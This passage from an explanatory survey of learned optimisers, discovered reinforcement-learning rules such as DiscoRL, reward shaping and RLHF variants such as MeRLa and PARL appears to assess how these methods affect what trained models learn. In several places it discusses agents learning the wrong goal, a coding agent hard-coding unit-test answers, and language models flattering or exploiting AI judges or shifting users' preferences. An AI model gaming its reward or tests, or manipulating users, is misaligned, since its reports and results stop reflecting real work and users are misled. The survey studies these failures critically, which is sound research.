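| Celo2 with ELO | 76.1% | 76.4% |

Celo2 with ELO also beat Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters, but Muon had the lowest loss at 1.3 billion. The researchers acknowledge that their optimisers carry over to larger models less well than strong hand-designed ones. They suspect the cause is meta-training on four tiny tasks, which is plausible but untested. So far, the results give no reason to expect learned optimisers to outperform hand-designed ones at the sizes where the savings would matter most.

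*Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (Choi, Maulana and Jung, October 2026) limits the network to weighting stored gradients. The optimiser stores the latest gradient and averages over earlier stretches of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps. Each further average would cover twice as many steps as the last, so 17 stored gradients would cover 131,071 steps. A network with 37,389 parameters gives each stored gradient a non-negative weight, shared by up to 256 parameters of the model being trained, and the weighted sum is the update. Meta-training took 0.87 GPU-hours.

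The optimiser beat Adam on a tiny version of the language model BERT (validation loss 3.46 against 3.81) and narrowly on a tiny GPT (4.25 against 4.27). It averaged 76.5% accuracy on nine graph-classification tests, against Adam's 73.8%. However, the baselines used default settings on every task, and the earlier tuning results show that a wider search can easily reverse such comparisons. Both language models had only two layers, and Adam still trained their embeddings and output layers. When the learned optimiser updated every parameter, it lost to Adam on both models. Each GPT step took 2.3 times as long as with Adam. Choi and colleagues have shown that reweighting old gradients can work in small models, but they did not test it against Muon or another learned optimiser.

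### What the guarantees cover

A network that computes updates can produce bad ones, and nothing in its design ensures that training converges. *Safeguarded Learned Convex Optimization* (Heaton, Chen and colleagues, 2020) adds a check and a fallback. Let T(x) be the result of taking one step of a conventional method, such as gradient descent, from the current point x. The residual ‖x − T(x)‖ is the distance this step moves x, and it is zero exactly when x is a solution. The algorithm accepts the learned optimiser's proposed point y if ‖y − T(y)‖ ≤ αμ, where α is below 1 and μ is a reference value based on earlier residuals. Otherwise, it moves to T(x).

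For the loss ½x² with a step size of 0.5, T(x) = x/2. At x = 4 the residual is 2, which is also the first value of μ. With α = 0.9, the algorithm accepts any proposal with a residual of at most 1.8, meaning any y between −3.6 and 3.6. If the network proposes y = −10, the algorithm moves to T(4) = 2 instead.

The theorem states that the distance to the set of solutions shrinks to zero. Either the algorithm accepts proposals infinitely often, which forces μ and the residual to zero, or from some step on it uses only the conventional method, which converges anyway. The proof assumes that:

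- a solution exists, and the solutions are exactly the points that T leaves in place;
- T is an average of staying put and a map that never moves two points further apart;
- the residual grows without limit far from the origin.

Convex problems can meet these conditions, but the loss of a deep network generally doesn't.

Vítků, Prémont-Schwarz and Feyereisl (2022), in *A Simple Guard for Learned Optimizers*, use a simpler check that compares the losses after a learned step and a conventional step and keeps the better result. Their convergence theorem assumes a smooth, strongly convex loss, suitably small learning rates and, for training on random batches, gradients that are right on average and have bounded variance. Without convexity, they claim only convergence to a local minimum. In practice, they let both optimisers take ten steps before comparing them, because the learned one often raises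 the loss at first. They estimate the losses from ten batches of data, and near a minimum the error in that estimate can exceed the difference between the two optimisers' losses. They suspect this is why one guarded run began to diverge after 20,000 steps.

A different kind of guarantee concerns performance on new tasks. PAC-Bayes bounds apply to a method that draws its optimiser at random from a distribution Q, which the designers choose after seeing n training tasks. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, a standard version states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

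expected loss on a new task ≤ average loss on the n tasks + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n).

Here P is a distribution fixed before anyone sees the tasks, and KL measures how far Q is from P. With 1,000 tasks and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.08 for a KL of 5 and 0.17 for a KL of 50. Sucker and Ochs developed bounds of this kind for learned optimisers. According to *Data-Driven Performance Guarantees for Classical and Learned Optimizers* (2024), their results assume a fixed initialisation and a specific form of optimiser, either a gradient step with learned hyperparameters or, in later work, a small network.

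The standard bound also requires the new task to come from the same distribution as the training tasks. It therefore doesn't cover the field's most impressive result, the transfer from 8×8 images to billion-parameter language models, because the two don't share a distribution in any useful sense. And since the bound applies to the average over tasks, a learned optimiser can still fail badly on individual ones.

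Neither kind of guarantee includes a term for the goal the model learns. If every door in training is red, the door-seeking and red-seeking maze agents would both belong to Heaton and colleagues' set of solutions. A PAC-Bayes bound would apply only to new mazes of the same kind, where the two agents score equally.

### Can the optimiser change what a model learns?

When several solutions have the same training loss, the update rule can determine which one training reaches. Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, starts at w = (0, 0) and trains on one example with inputs (1, 1) and target 2. Gradient descent moves both weights equally and ends at (1, 1). A rule that takes steps three times as large for w₁ ends at (1.5, 0.5). Both models fit the example perfectly, but for the inputs (1, 0) the first predicts 1 and the second predicts 1.5.

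Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that such effects matter in real networks, and that researchers should design optimisers for the kind of solution they produce as well as for speed. Their main example is forgetting, which they tested by training small networks on three scrambled versions of MNIST, one after another, with SGD, AdamW or Shampoo. Unlike AdamW, Shampoo takes account of how parameters affect each other's gradients. They tuned each optimiser separately, started all three from the same parameters and repeated the experiment over ten seeds. The Shampoo networks kept the most accuracy across the three tasks, and their internal representations occupied fewer dimensions.

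In a second test, the networks trained on the digits in pairs, first 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on. After the last pair, the Adam network did well only on that pair, and a lower learning rate didn't help. The Shampoo network also forgot earlier pairs, but less. Pascanu and colleagues think SGD and Adam make many small detours that spread a task over more of the network than it needs, so later tasks overwrite more of what the network learned.

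Their other example is sparsity, where most weights are near zero and engineers can delete them with little loss. Multiplying each weight's step by |θ|^β, with β above zero, makes small weights hard to move. With β = 1 and equal gradients, a weight of 0.01 takes a step a hundred times smaller than a weight of 1, so training mostly uses weights that are already large. This deliberately slows convergence. The evidence that it works comes from an earlier method that reparameterises the model instead, and Pascanu and colleagues argue that the two approaches are equivalent.

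Pascanu and colleagues call these examples "more akin to thought experiments", and the networks were tiny. They also concede that changing how a model represents its parameters could achieve anything that changing the optimiser can, though this is often impractical for an already trained model. Another objection is that researchers shouldn't build in preferences by hand when data could supply them. They reply that every optimiser has some preference, so it is better to know what that preference is.

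The ELO experiments suggest the same at a larger scale. The learned optimisers tended to overfit under the image augmentation (random changes to the training pictures) that suited AdamW, and they needed stronger augmentation to get their best results. So the choice of optimiser affected how well the trained model handled new images, even with the same data and architecture.

None of these experiments measures a goal, but they show that an optimiser can affect forgetting, sparsity and overfitting, so it can probably affect goals too. An outer loop that scores only training loss, as VeLO's did, gives the designers no control over such effects. It rates two optimisers with the same training loss equally, even if one tends to produce door-seekers and the other red-seekers. The designers could instead score the trained agents on mazes with blue doors. The outer loop would then favour update rules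 that lead to door-seeking, if any of the rules it can express do so reliably.

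## DiscoRL, a learning rule discovered by meta-gradients

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, such as a game, and receives numerical rewards. A learning rule uses this experience to adjust the agent so that it earns a higher return. The return is the sum of the agent's rewards over time, usually with later rewards counting for less.

Learned optimisers such as VeLO turn gradients into update steps, but people still write the loss that produces the gradients. DiscoRL, which Oh, Kemaev and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (*Nature*, 2025), learns the loss itself. The outer loop still evaluates each version of the loss by the environment's reward, so DiscoRL doesn't learn what counts as success.

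### From a learned target to a learned rule

Many hand-written rules work by giving the agent a target. Suppose an agent estimates v(s), the return it can expect from state s. It takes one step, receives a reward r and arrives in state s′. A standard target for v(s) is then

G = r + γ·v(s′),

where γ, the discount factor, is usually a little below 1. If r = 1, γ = 0.9 and v(s′) = 5, the target is 5.5, and the rule moves an old estimate of 4 part of the way towards it. Correcting one estimate with another in this way is called bootstrapping.

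*Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online* (Xu, van Hasselt and colleagues, 2020) replaced this formula with a neural network that takes a stretch of experience and outputs G. The agent makes several updates towards the network's targets. A conventional loss based on the rewards then scores the updated agent on fresh experience, and the meta-gradient adjusts the network. Xu and colleagues learned a target instead of a whole loss because moving towards a target seemed less likely to make training diverge.

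The method was tested on Catch, a small game in which a paddle has to catch a falling pellet. Each update covered only three moves, and an agent that looks only three moves ahead can't play Catch perfectly. The trained agent learned to play perfectly, so the network must have found some form of bootstrapping. On 57 Atari games, with an added heuristic that encouraged consistent predictions, the method beat the median score of a strong hand-designed baseline.

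That network learned a rule for one agent in one game while the agent was training. Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, looked for a rule that would work in many environments, and called the result Learned Policy Gradient (LPG). An LPG agent outputs its policy π, the probability of each action, and a vector y of 30 numbers to which the designers assign no meaning. The rule is a recurrent network with parameters η. It returns a number π̂ for each action taken and a target ŷ for the vector, and the agent's parameters move in the direction

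Δθ ∝ E[∇log π(a|s)·π̂ − α·∇KL(y(s)‖ŷ)].

The first term makes an action more likely if π̂ is positive and less likely if it is negative. The second term pulls y towards ŷ, with strength α. The outer loop chooses η to maximise the average return of trained agents across environments and starting parameters. Because of memory limits, the researchers had to use a horizon shorter than an agent's lifetime, so the short-horizon bias found in learning-rate tuning could also affect a learned rule.

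LPG's outer loop used 15 toy environments, mostly grid worlds where agents collect objects. Agents that then trained on Atari with the frozen rule scored above human level on 14 games, although LPG generally lagged behind good hand-designed rules. It was important that the meaning of y was learned, since a version that relied on a conventional value function did much worse on the training environments. A small regression network could recover the true values of states from y almost as accurately as a conventional method estimates them.

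LPG's predictions are not guaranteed to converge, because nothing in the meta-objective prevents them from cycling or diverging. In tests on 128 grid worlds, however, predictions from different starting points ended up almost identical.

### How DiscoRL works

DiscoRL uses the same idea with far more computation and much harder games. Discovery repeats these steps:

1. A large population of agents trains in parallel, each in its own environment. Each agent outputs a policy and several kinds of predictions, including a vector of 600 numbers with no preset meaning.
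2. A shared meta-network takes an agent's actions, rewards and predictions, and outputs targets for its policy and predictions. The meta-network starts with random parameters, so its first targets are useless.
3. Each agent adjusts its parameters to bring its outputs closer to the targets.
4. The outer loop estimates how well the updated agents perform and differentiates through their updates to find which changes to the meta-network would have raised their return. It combines the results from all the agents and changes the meta-network accordingly.
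5. When an agent reaches the end of its lifetime, a fresh one replaces it.

After discovery, engineers freeze the meta-network and use it to train new agents from scratch. Gaspard (2026), who repeated the procedure at a smaller scale in *GREMLIN*, gives DiscoRL's agent lifetimes as 20 to 200 million steps. DiscoRL's largest run used 2,048 TPU cores for 60 hours, or about 170 core-months, far less than VeLO's 4,000 TPU-months.

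The first rule, Disco57, was discovered using the 57 standard Atari games. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a summary, reports an interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of the scores) of 13.86 on those games and describes this as better than earlier hand-designed rules. Researchers usually scale Atari scores so that 0 is random play and 1 is a human player's score. The agents that scored 13.86 were new, but they played the same games used to discover the rule, so the figure doesn't measure transfer to other games.

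The transfer tests used ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and DMLab-30, a set of tasks in three-dimensional worlds. Oh and colleagues added both sets to the training games to produce Disco103. Disco103 is the stronger rule, but its ProcGen results are not evidence of transfer because ProcGen was part of its training. They also tested both rules on the survival game Crafter, the dungeon game NetHack and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, which were not used to train either rule. They report that DiscoRL matched or beat the best existing methods on several benchmarks, and that it improved as the number and variety of training environments increased.

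The predictions contained information about events a moderate time ahead, such as large rewards and how random the agent's future choices would be. Nobody had specified that agents should predict these things. Predicting them became part of the rule because agents that learned to do so went on to get more reward.

### Why a learned loss needs an outside measure

The meta-network can output any targets, provided that agents trained on them earn a high return. Researchers keep this condition because, without it, a learned loss could become vacuous, for instance by treating every output as maximally rewarding (Gershman, 2025, *Subjective functions*).

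The simplest example of this problem is a loss that is always zero. Suppose the engineer with the spam filter trains it on a loss that a network computes and that can't go below zero. If she sets the outer loop to minimize that same loss after training, it can make the loss zero for every email and every answer. The gradient is then also zero, so training changes nothing, and an untrained filter gets a perfect score.

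In the notation of the two-level problem, setting L_outer equal to L_inner makes η appear directly in the meta-objective, so the outer loop can lower the score by changing η while θ stays the same. This usually can't happen in ordinary hyperparameter tuning, because η doesn't appear directly in the meta-objective.

She can fix this by going back to counting mistakes on 1,000 held-out emails, so that the size of the learned loss no longer matters. If half of the emails are spam and the untrained filter lets everything through, the zero loss leaves 500 mistakes, and any loss that trains the filter to block more spam than real emails will leave fewer.

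DiscoRL would be vacuous if its meta-network returned each agent's current outputs as its targets. Every agent would match its targets exactly and learn nothing. Its return would stay at the level of an untrained agent, so almost any rule that taught it something would score better in the outer loop. Gaspard found that agents trained by a randomly initialised meta-network, a similar starting point, scored about the same as agents choosing actions at random.

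An outside measure may not be the only protection. Gershman proposes that agents choose their own goals by expected prediction error, U = V − V̂, where V is the return an agent would get from pursuing a goal and V̂ is its current estimate of that return. If an agent made everything rewarding, V̂ would soon rise to match V, and U would fall to zero. Gershman has not yet turned this into a practical algorithm. Even if it works, it would be of little use to designers who want an agent to pursue a specific goal, because the agent would stop pursuing that goal once it had mastered it.

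### How well the rule carries over

Disco103 is public, so others have been able to test it. Gaspard compared it with DQN, a hand-designed rule from 2015, and with a new rule discovered on 16 artificial games. The agents were small networks that trained for 4 million steps. These are the mean returns of five agents per game, where higher is better:

| Game | Untrained rule | Gaspard's rule | Disco103 | DQN |
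|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.42 | 3.48 | 1.55 | 9.18 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

DQN did better than Disco103 on four of the six games, and the gap on Seaquest is small compared with the spread between agents. The *Nature* results came from much larger agents that saw the screen and trained for 200 million steps, while Gaspard's agents received the console's memory contents, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other. But someone with a small agent and a small budget can't assume the discovered rule is the better choice.

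Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, multiplied every reward in a game by a constant, which changes the numbers that enter the rule but not the best way to play. On Catch, Disco103 got at least 80% of the way from random to perfect play for every tested multiplier from 0.001 to 1,000. When Luo wiped the meta-network's memory after each update, the range shrank to 1 to 1,000. On a longer version of Catch, even the intact rule worked over a range of only three powers of ten. A designer could therefore specify the right reward and still get a poorly trained agent because of the reward's scale.

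Luo also reversed the controls of Catch partway through training. DQN did slightly better than Disco103 when both had equally large stores of past experience. Disco103 seemed to recover much better when DQN had a larger store, because DQN was then still learning from a lot of experience from before the change. As with SGD and Adam, the comparison depended on a setting that a reader could easily overlook.

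### From high return to the intended goal

If a rule earns high return in games that weren't used to discover it, that doesn't show that agents trained by it want what their designers want. One reason is that researchers train a fresh agent in each new game, on that game's own reward, for millions of steps, and then measure how well it plays that same game, so the game is new only to the rule. The result is good evidence that the rule can train agents, but little evidence about what one of those agents would do somewhere unfamiliar, which is where a wrong goal would show.

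The rule also encodes very little about what people want. LPG does not take the agent's observations as input, so the same network can train agents in a grid world and on Atari. Such a rule trains agents to increase whatever reward the environment supplies. In Gaspard's experiment, the rewards in the 16 training games came from random neural networks. Half of the reward depended on copying one random network's choices, and the other half was a second network's score for the resulting state. Neither half reflects a human goal, yet all five LunarLander agents trained with the resulting rule landed the spacecraft better than all five trained with the untrained rule.

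A better learning rule would help an agent maximize a bad reward just as well as a good one. If a team rewards a coding agent for passing unit tests, a faster rule may just help the agent learn to hard-code the answers sooner. This hardly matters in Atari, where the reward is the score and the researchers want a high score, but most tasks outside games have no number that matches what people want so closely.

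Even with a well-chosen reward, a high return may not reflect what an individual agent has learned. In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Luo and Li (2026) trained Disco103 agents alongside partners that were also learning. They swapped trained and untrained versions of agent and partner to see where the gains came from. In a navigation task, the team's return rose by 1.066 even though the agent's own contribution fell by 0.119, because gains from the partner's progress and from habits that worked only for that pair outweighed the agent's decline.

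Hand-designed rules can have the same problem. In Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, agents trained with the hand-designed method MAPPO scored 18.49 with their own partners but 2.99 with unfamiliar ones, while Disco103 agents scored 9.96 with unfamiliar ones. After eight times as much training on the navigation task, Disco103 also overtook MAPPO both with its own partner and with others. Luo and Li call their findings laws, but a few small simulations don't justify that term, and the two systems differ in more than their learning rules. Still, swapping partners takes little compute and can reveal failures that an ordinary return curve doesn't show.

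The meta-objective also can't distinguish the door-seeking maze agent from the red-seeking one. A rule like LPG has no direct access to the colours either, and could treat the two agents differently only if their action probabilities or predictions differed. It might still favour one by accident, just as Shampoo happened to produce networks that forget less, but nothing in its training would make it favour the right one.

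In Turner's account, reward strengthens computations. Under LPG, π̂ strengthens them instead, and it can be positive for an action that earned no reward. DiscoRL also trains agents on predictions that carry information about upcoming large rewards, and these could give an agent thoughts about reward that training might then reinforce. This is speculative, and conventional value functions may have the same effect.

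An outer loop with 103 varied games does, to some extent, favour rules that produce flexible agents. ProcGen generates new levels, so an agent that memorises one layout will do badly on the next, and a rule that encourages memorising will earn less return. But each agent trains in only one game, and its score depends only on the variation within that game. Oh et al. (2020) expected discovered rules to shift researchers' work from designing algorithms to building the right set of environments, and warned that a rule might pick up unintended bias from those environments.

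## Rewards chosen by an outer loop

DiscoRL's outer loop changes how an agent learns from reward, but not the reward itself. An outer loop can also choose the reward. The designer then judges the agent by one measure and trains it on another, and the best measure for training is often different from the one used for judging.

### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, compare this to evolution, which selects animals for reproductive success but gives them hunger and curiosity to learn from. They call the designer's measure the fitness function, F. For a given agent and a set R of possible rewards, the optimal reward is

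r* = the r in R that maximises E[F(h)],

where h is the history of the agent's whole life as it learns from r in a randomly drawn environment. The search for r* shares its name with Sorg's 2011 dissertation, *The Optimal Reward Problem*. In the terms of the two-level problem, r is the meta-parameter and F is the meta-objective.

In Singh and colleagues' first experiment, an agent lived for 75,000 steps on a 6×6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by one for every step it was not hungry. Drinking added nothing to fitness directly, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. They tried 3,240 rewards that depended only on hunger and thirst. The best one gave a hungry agent −0.05 per step if it was also thirsty and −0.01 if it wasn't. Every reward that beat the best one that ignored thirst penalized thirst in this way. Too large a penalty lowered fitness, because the agent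 then drank so much that it seldom ate.

An agent with unlimited computation could work out for itself that water leads to food. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) conjecture in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that such an agent would gain nothing from a reward different from the designer's, and that these rewards help other agents by making up for their limits.

One of their experiments shows how large the benefit can be. A simulated bird lives in three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one of them. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The designer's reward is 1 for each worm eaten and 0 otherwise. The bird can see a worm only when standing on it, and doesn't remember which corridors it has checked. It counts what has followed each action in each place and plans as if those counts fully described the world.

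Sorg and colleagues let the outer loop choose β₁ and β₂ in the reward

r = β₁ · (1 if the bird has just eaten) + β₂ · (1 − 1/c),

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. The second part is a novelty bonus. It is 0 for repeating an action immediately and 0.9 for repeating it after ten steps. The search settled on β₁ = 0.147 and β₂ = 0.989. The results are averages over 200 runs of 200,000 steps:

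| Bird | Worms per step | Worms per run |
|---|---|---|
| Moves at random | 0.0060 | 1,200 |
| Learns from the designer's reward | 0.0000086 | 1.7 |
| Learns from the best reward found | 0.0745 | 14,900 |
| Keeps track of where worms could be | 0.1153 | 23,060 |

The bird that learned from the designer's own reward ate fewer than two worms per run, far fewer than a bird moving at random. This is probably because its model of the world assumes that an untried action does nothing. Once the bird has found a worm, the only route to food it knows is back to that spot. The next worm is always somewhere else and stays there until the bird eats it. The bird keeps returning to an empty corridor, where its estimate of the chance of food falls but never reaches zero. With the novelty bonus, the bird checks the other corridors.

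The best reward gives novelty almost seven times the weight of eating. It works well for getting this particular bird to eat worms, which is all the designer cares about, but it describes that goal badly. If engineers later gave the bird a memory but kept the reward, it might well eat fewer worms than it would with the plain reward, because it would be better at finding novelty for its own sake. In a related experiment, the bird could see the worm but plan only a few steps ahead. A different reward helped, but the benefit disappeared once the bird could plan eight steps ahead.

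### A bonus that leaves the best policy unchanged

A bonus meant to help an agent can also distract it. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. They report, in a passage quoted in Klassen's *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), that the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It earned reward whenever the circle took it towards the goal and lost none when it rode away.

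Ng, Harada and Russell published a remedy in 1999. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, as a rough guess at how promising the state is. Each move from s to s′ then earns an extra reward of

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. They proved that the policies that are optimal with this bonus are exactly the ones that are optimal without it.

The reason is that the bonuses cancel. If the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, … s_T, its discounted bonuses add up to

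[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᵀ⁻¹[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The potentials in between cancel, because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The term γᵀΦ(s_T) is zero if the designer gives final states a potential of zero. If the process never ends, the term shrinks to zero as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. The bonus therefore shifts the return of every policy by the same amount and cannot change how the policies rank.

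Three states are enough to check this. An agent starts at A and can move to B. From B it can return to A or move to the goal G, where the episode ends. Reaching G earns a reward of 10, every other move earns 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Suppose one designer adds a bonus of 3 for every move from A to B, while another uses the potentials Φ(A) = 1, Φ(B) = 3 and Φ(G) = 0. The second designer's bonuses are 1.7 for A to B, −2.1 for B to A and −3 for B to G.

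| Plan | Original return | With the simple bonus | With potentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B to G | 9 | 12 | 8 |
| Back and forth between A and B forever | 0 | 15.8 | −1 |

With the simple bonus, the agent gets the highest return by going back and forth forever, as in the bicycle example. With potentials, the returns of both plans fall by the same amount, Φ(A) = 1, so going to the goal remains the better plan.

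*Reward Shaping* traces the result back to work by Porteus in 1975. It also describes a partial converse by Ng and colleagues, in which no other form of added reward preserves the optimal policies, given an assumption about which transitions are possible. The bird's novelty bonus does not have this form. It is never negative, so it accumulates instead of cancelling and keeps the bird exploring all its life.

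### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem concerns optimal policies, and real training usually stops before it finds one. Klassen points out that near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal, since every return shifts by the same amount. But this doesn't determine which policy an agent has reached when training ends.

Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves that an agent trained with this bonus makes the same updates as an agent trained without it whose initial value estimates include the potentials. The bonus therefore acts like a first guess that experience can correct, and a good guess can save a lot of training. In the three-state example, the true values of A and B are 9 and 10. With these as potentials, moving from B to G earns a total of 0 and moving back to A earns −1.9, so even an agent that looks only one step ahead chooses correctly.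 Potentials of 20 for A and 0 for B would send the same agent back to A, because going back would earn 18 and reaching the goal only 10. The theorem holds in both cases, but an agent with too little foresight or training would get very different results from the two sets of potentials.

The proof also takes the original reward as given. DeepMind (2020) attributes gaming to a misspecified task rather than to a flaw in the learning algorithm, and potentials don't correct the specification. A reward that favours hard-coded answers to unit tests will still favour them after the team adds the bonus.

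### Rewards that suit only one learner

Since the best reward depends on the agent's limits, a reward chosen for one agent may be a poor one for another. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, tested this in a modified version of the food-and-water world, with 200-step episodes. They trained agents with 5,196 different rewards and ranked the rewards by how many steps the agents spent not hungry. Then they changed one setting of the learning algorithm and ranked the rewards again.

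The two rankings had little in common. Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.07 when the discount factor changed from 0.99 to 0.8, and 0.11 when the learning rate changed from 0.25 to 0.05.

They also compared four learning algorithms on 107 rewards. One reward scored 232,055 with the algorithm DDQN and 107 with A2C, averaged over ten runs each. They had picked this reward because the gap was so large, so luck probably exaggerated it, as with the best of many tuning trials. In 30 further runs, the gap was smaller but still very large, with scores of about 139,000 and 15,000, going by the midpoints of the reported intervals. Results were more consistent between A2C and a third algorithm, PPO. Their rankings of the rewards had a τ of 0.25, and the best reward for both was the designer's own measure.

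Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people with reinforcement-learning experience an hour to design a reward and choose an algorithm for the same task. Only 47% submitted a reward whose best policy solved the task in every layout. Among 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easy layouts, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did clearly better than the one they submitted with at least one standard algorithm.

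The rewards were invalid mainly because participants scored each state by how good it seemed and forgot that rewards add up, which is the same kind of mistake the bicycle's designers made. One participant gave 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, 1 for being neither, and negative rewards for the two thirsty states. These rewards rank the states sensibly, but the best policy under them is to stand at the water and drink forever.

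These results all come from one toy world, as Booth and colleagues acknowledge, but they still matter for automated reward search, which usually finds a reward first and then tunes other settings around it. Booth and colleagues suggest that searching for the reward and the other settings together may work better. Either way, a designer who replaces the learning algorithm should recheck the reward.

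### A learned bonus for language models

Developers train many language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains to raise its score from the reward model, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Chu (2026), in *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adds a learned bonus to that score:

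R̂(x, y) = R(x, y) + αΦ(x, y).

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, R the reward model's score and α = 0.3. The bonus Φ is now a score for a whole answer, not the potential of a state. A small network computes Φ from a frozen language model's representations of the prompt and answer. The network learns from 64 auxiliary tasks, using a three-part loss. The first part is low when preferred answers get higher total rewards than rejected ones. The second favours a wide spread of rewards, and the third penalises the squared distance between Φ and the nearest potential-based bonus.

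Chu presents the method, MeRLa, as a two-level problem in which the inner loop performs RLHF on each task, but the published algorithm instead fits the bonus to pairs of answers and freezes it before training a language model. The outer loop never uses the behavior of a model trained with the bonus, so MeRLa is closer to adding a second reward model than to the bird experiment.

MeRLa's main theoretical claim is that the bonus leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Chu treats each partial answer as a state with a potential and sums the bonuses over the tokens (the pieces of text a model writes one at a time). In a proof sketch, Chu notes that the sum depends only on the first and last states and concludes that it does not depend on the policy. But the policy chooses the last state, which is the finished answer.

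Suppose two answers have base rewards of 1.0 and 0.9. Give the second finished answer a potential of 1 and everything else a potential of 0. With γ = 1, the bonus has the required form, yet it raises the second answer's total reward above the first's. In principle, any score for finished answers can be written this way, in which case the third part of the loss rules out nothing.

Giving every finished answer a potential of zero would restore the theorem's guarantee that the bonus preserves the optimum. With γ = 1, however, all answers to the same prompt would then get the same bonus. Chu mainly trains with GRPO, which scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt, so the bonus would cancel out. In this setting, a bonus that affects training can therefore change the optimum.

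A separate bound limits how much the bonus can change the ranking of answers, based on its distance from the potential-based form. Chu reports a final conservation loss (the third part) of 0.0034, takes the largest deviation to be about 0.003 and multiplies it by α to get a change of at most 0.001. But the 0.0034 is an average of squared deviations, which doesn't limit the largest one. The average would be the same if one answer in a thousand deviated by 1.84 and the rest by zero. After multiplying by α, that answer's reward would change by 0.55, more than the standard deviation of 0.35 that Chu reports for the shaped rewards.

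Rare errors matter because training steers the policy towards answers with high rewards. *The Perils Of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and Abate, 2024) shows that, for learned rewards in general, a reward model can have a low error on its data and still produce a policy with large regret, meaning that the policy falls far short of the best one by the true reward. This happens mainly because training changes which behaviours are common. The paper also proves that a low enough expected error guarantees low regret, but Chu doesn't show that MeRLa meets such a condition.

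The benchmark results are better than the theory. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, averaged over three runs, adding MeRLa to GRPO raised accuracy from 44.5% to 53.4% on the MATH problems and from 74.8% to 81.2% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check. Flattering or wordy answers wouldn't help much on either benchmark. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4-Turbo compares answers, the win rate rose from 84.3% to 90.8%.

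Chu goes further and claims that the trained models do not exhibit reward hacking. As evidence, Chu reports that their answers contained a 23% greater variety of short word sequences and that GPT-4 rated them higher on every quality tested, including honesty and safety. Greater variety is evidence against one kind of reward hacking, repeating a single high-scoring template, but a model can flatter or mislead in many different words. The GPT-4 scores are also weak evidence because the reward model learned from UltraFeedback, a dataset of feedback from AI models. A language model that learned to exploit preferences shared by AI judges would score well with both the reward model and GPT-4. A direct test would track the shaped reward alongside independent human ratings during training and check whether the reward keeps rising while the ratings fall. Chu reports no such test, so the claim is unproven.

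### Human feedback as the outer measure

One could fix MeRLa's missing inner loop by training a policy on each candidate reward and then asking people about the resulting behaviour. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *PARL*, write RLHF as a two-level problem of this kind:

choose ν to maximise G(ν, θ*(ν)), where θ*(ν) is the policy that earns the most under the reward r_ν.

The meta-objective G measures how well the reward predicts people's choices between pairs of behaviours. If r_ν gives two behaviours totals of R₀ and R₁, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is e^R₀/(e^R₀ + e^R₁). Totals of 2 and 1 give 73%. G is the average logarithm of the probability assigned to the choice people made.

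The pairs that people compare come from the trained policy, so changing the reward changes the pairs. Chakraborty and colleagues argue that ordinary RLHF ignores this dependence when it fits the reward. Their method accounts for it by implicit differentiation, and they report needing up to 63% fewer samples on simulated robot tasks. The method assumes that each reward has a single best policy, which is generally not true for large networks. But it addresses the cause of regret that Fluri and colleagues identify, because it evaluates the reward on behaviour from the policy that the reward produces.

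It also allows gaming at the outer level. When two behaviours are equally good, people split evenly between them, and the best possible average logarithm is ln 0.5, or −0.69. When one is so bad that people reject it 99 times in 100, the average can be as high as −0.06. Taken literally, the formula can give a higher score to a reward whose policy sometimes behaves badly than to one whose policy always behaves well, because the bad behaviour makes people's choices easier to predict. The meta-gradient contains a term that pushes in this direction, but it is unclear how much this matters in practice.

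Even without this problem, G would measure only agreement with people's choices. Chakraborty and colleagues assume that the distribution of those choices is unknown and can only be sampled. The samples cover only behaviours that people saw, and people can misjudge those. A model may also win approval by changing what its users prefer. And if people compare coding agents by test results alone, an outer loop that predicts their choices perfectly will learn to reward hard-coding.

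## DataRater and SEAL, which learn what data to train on

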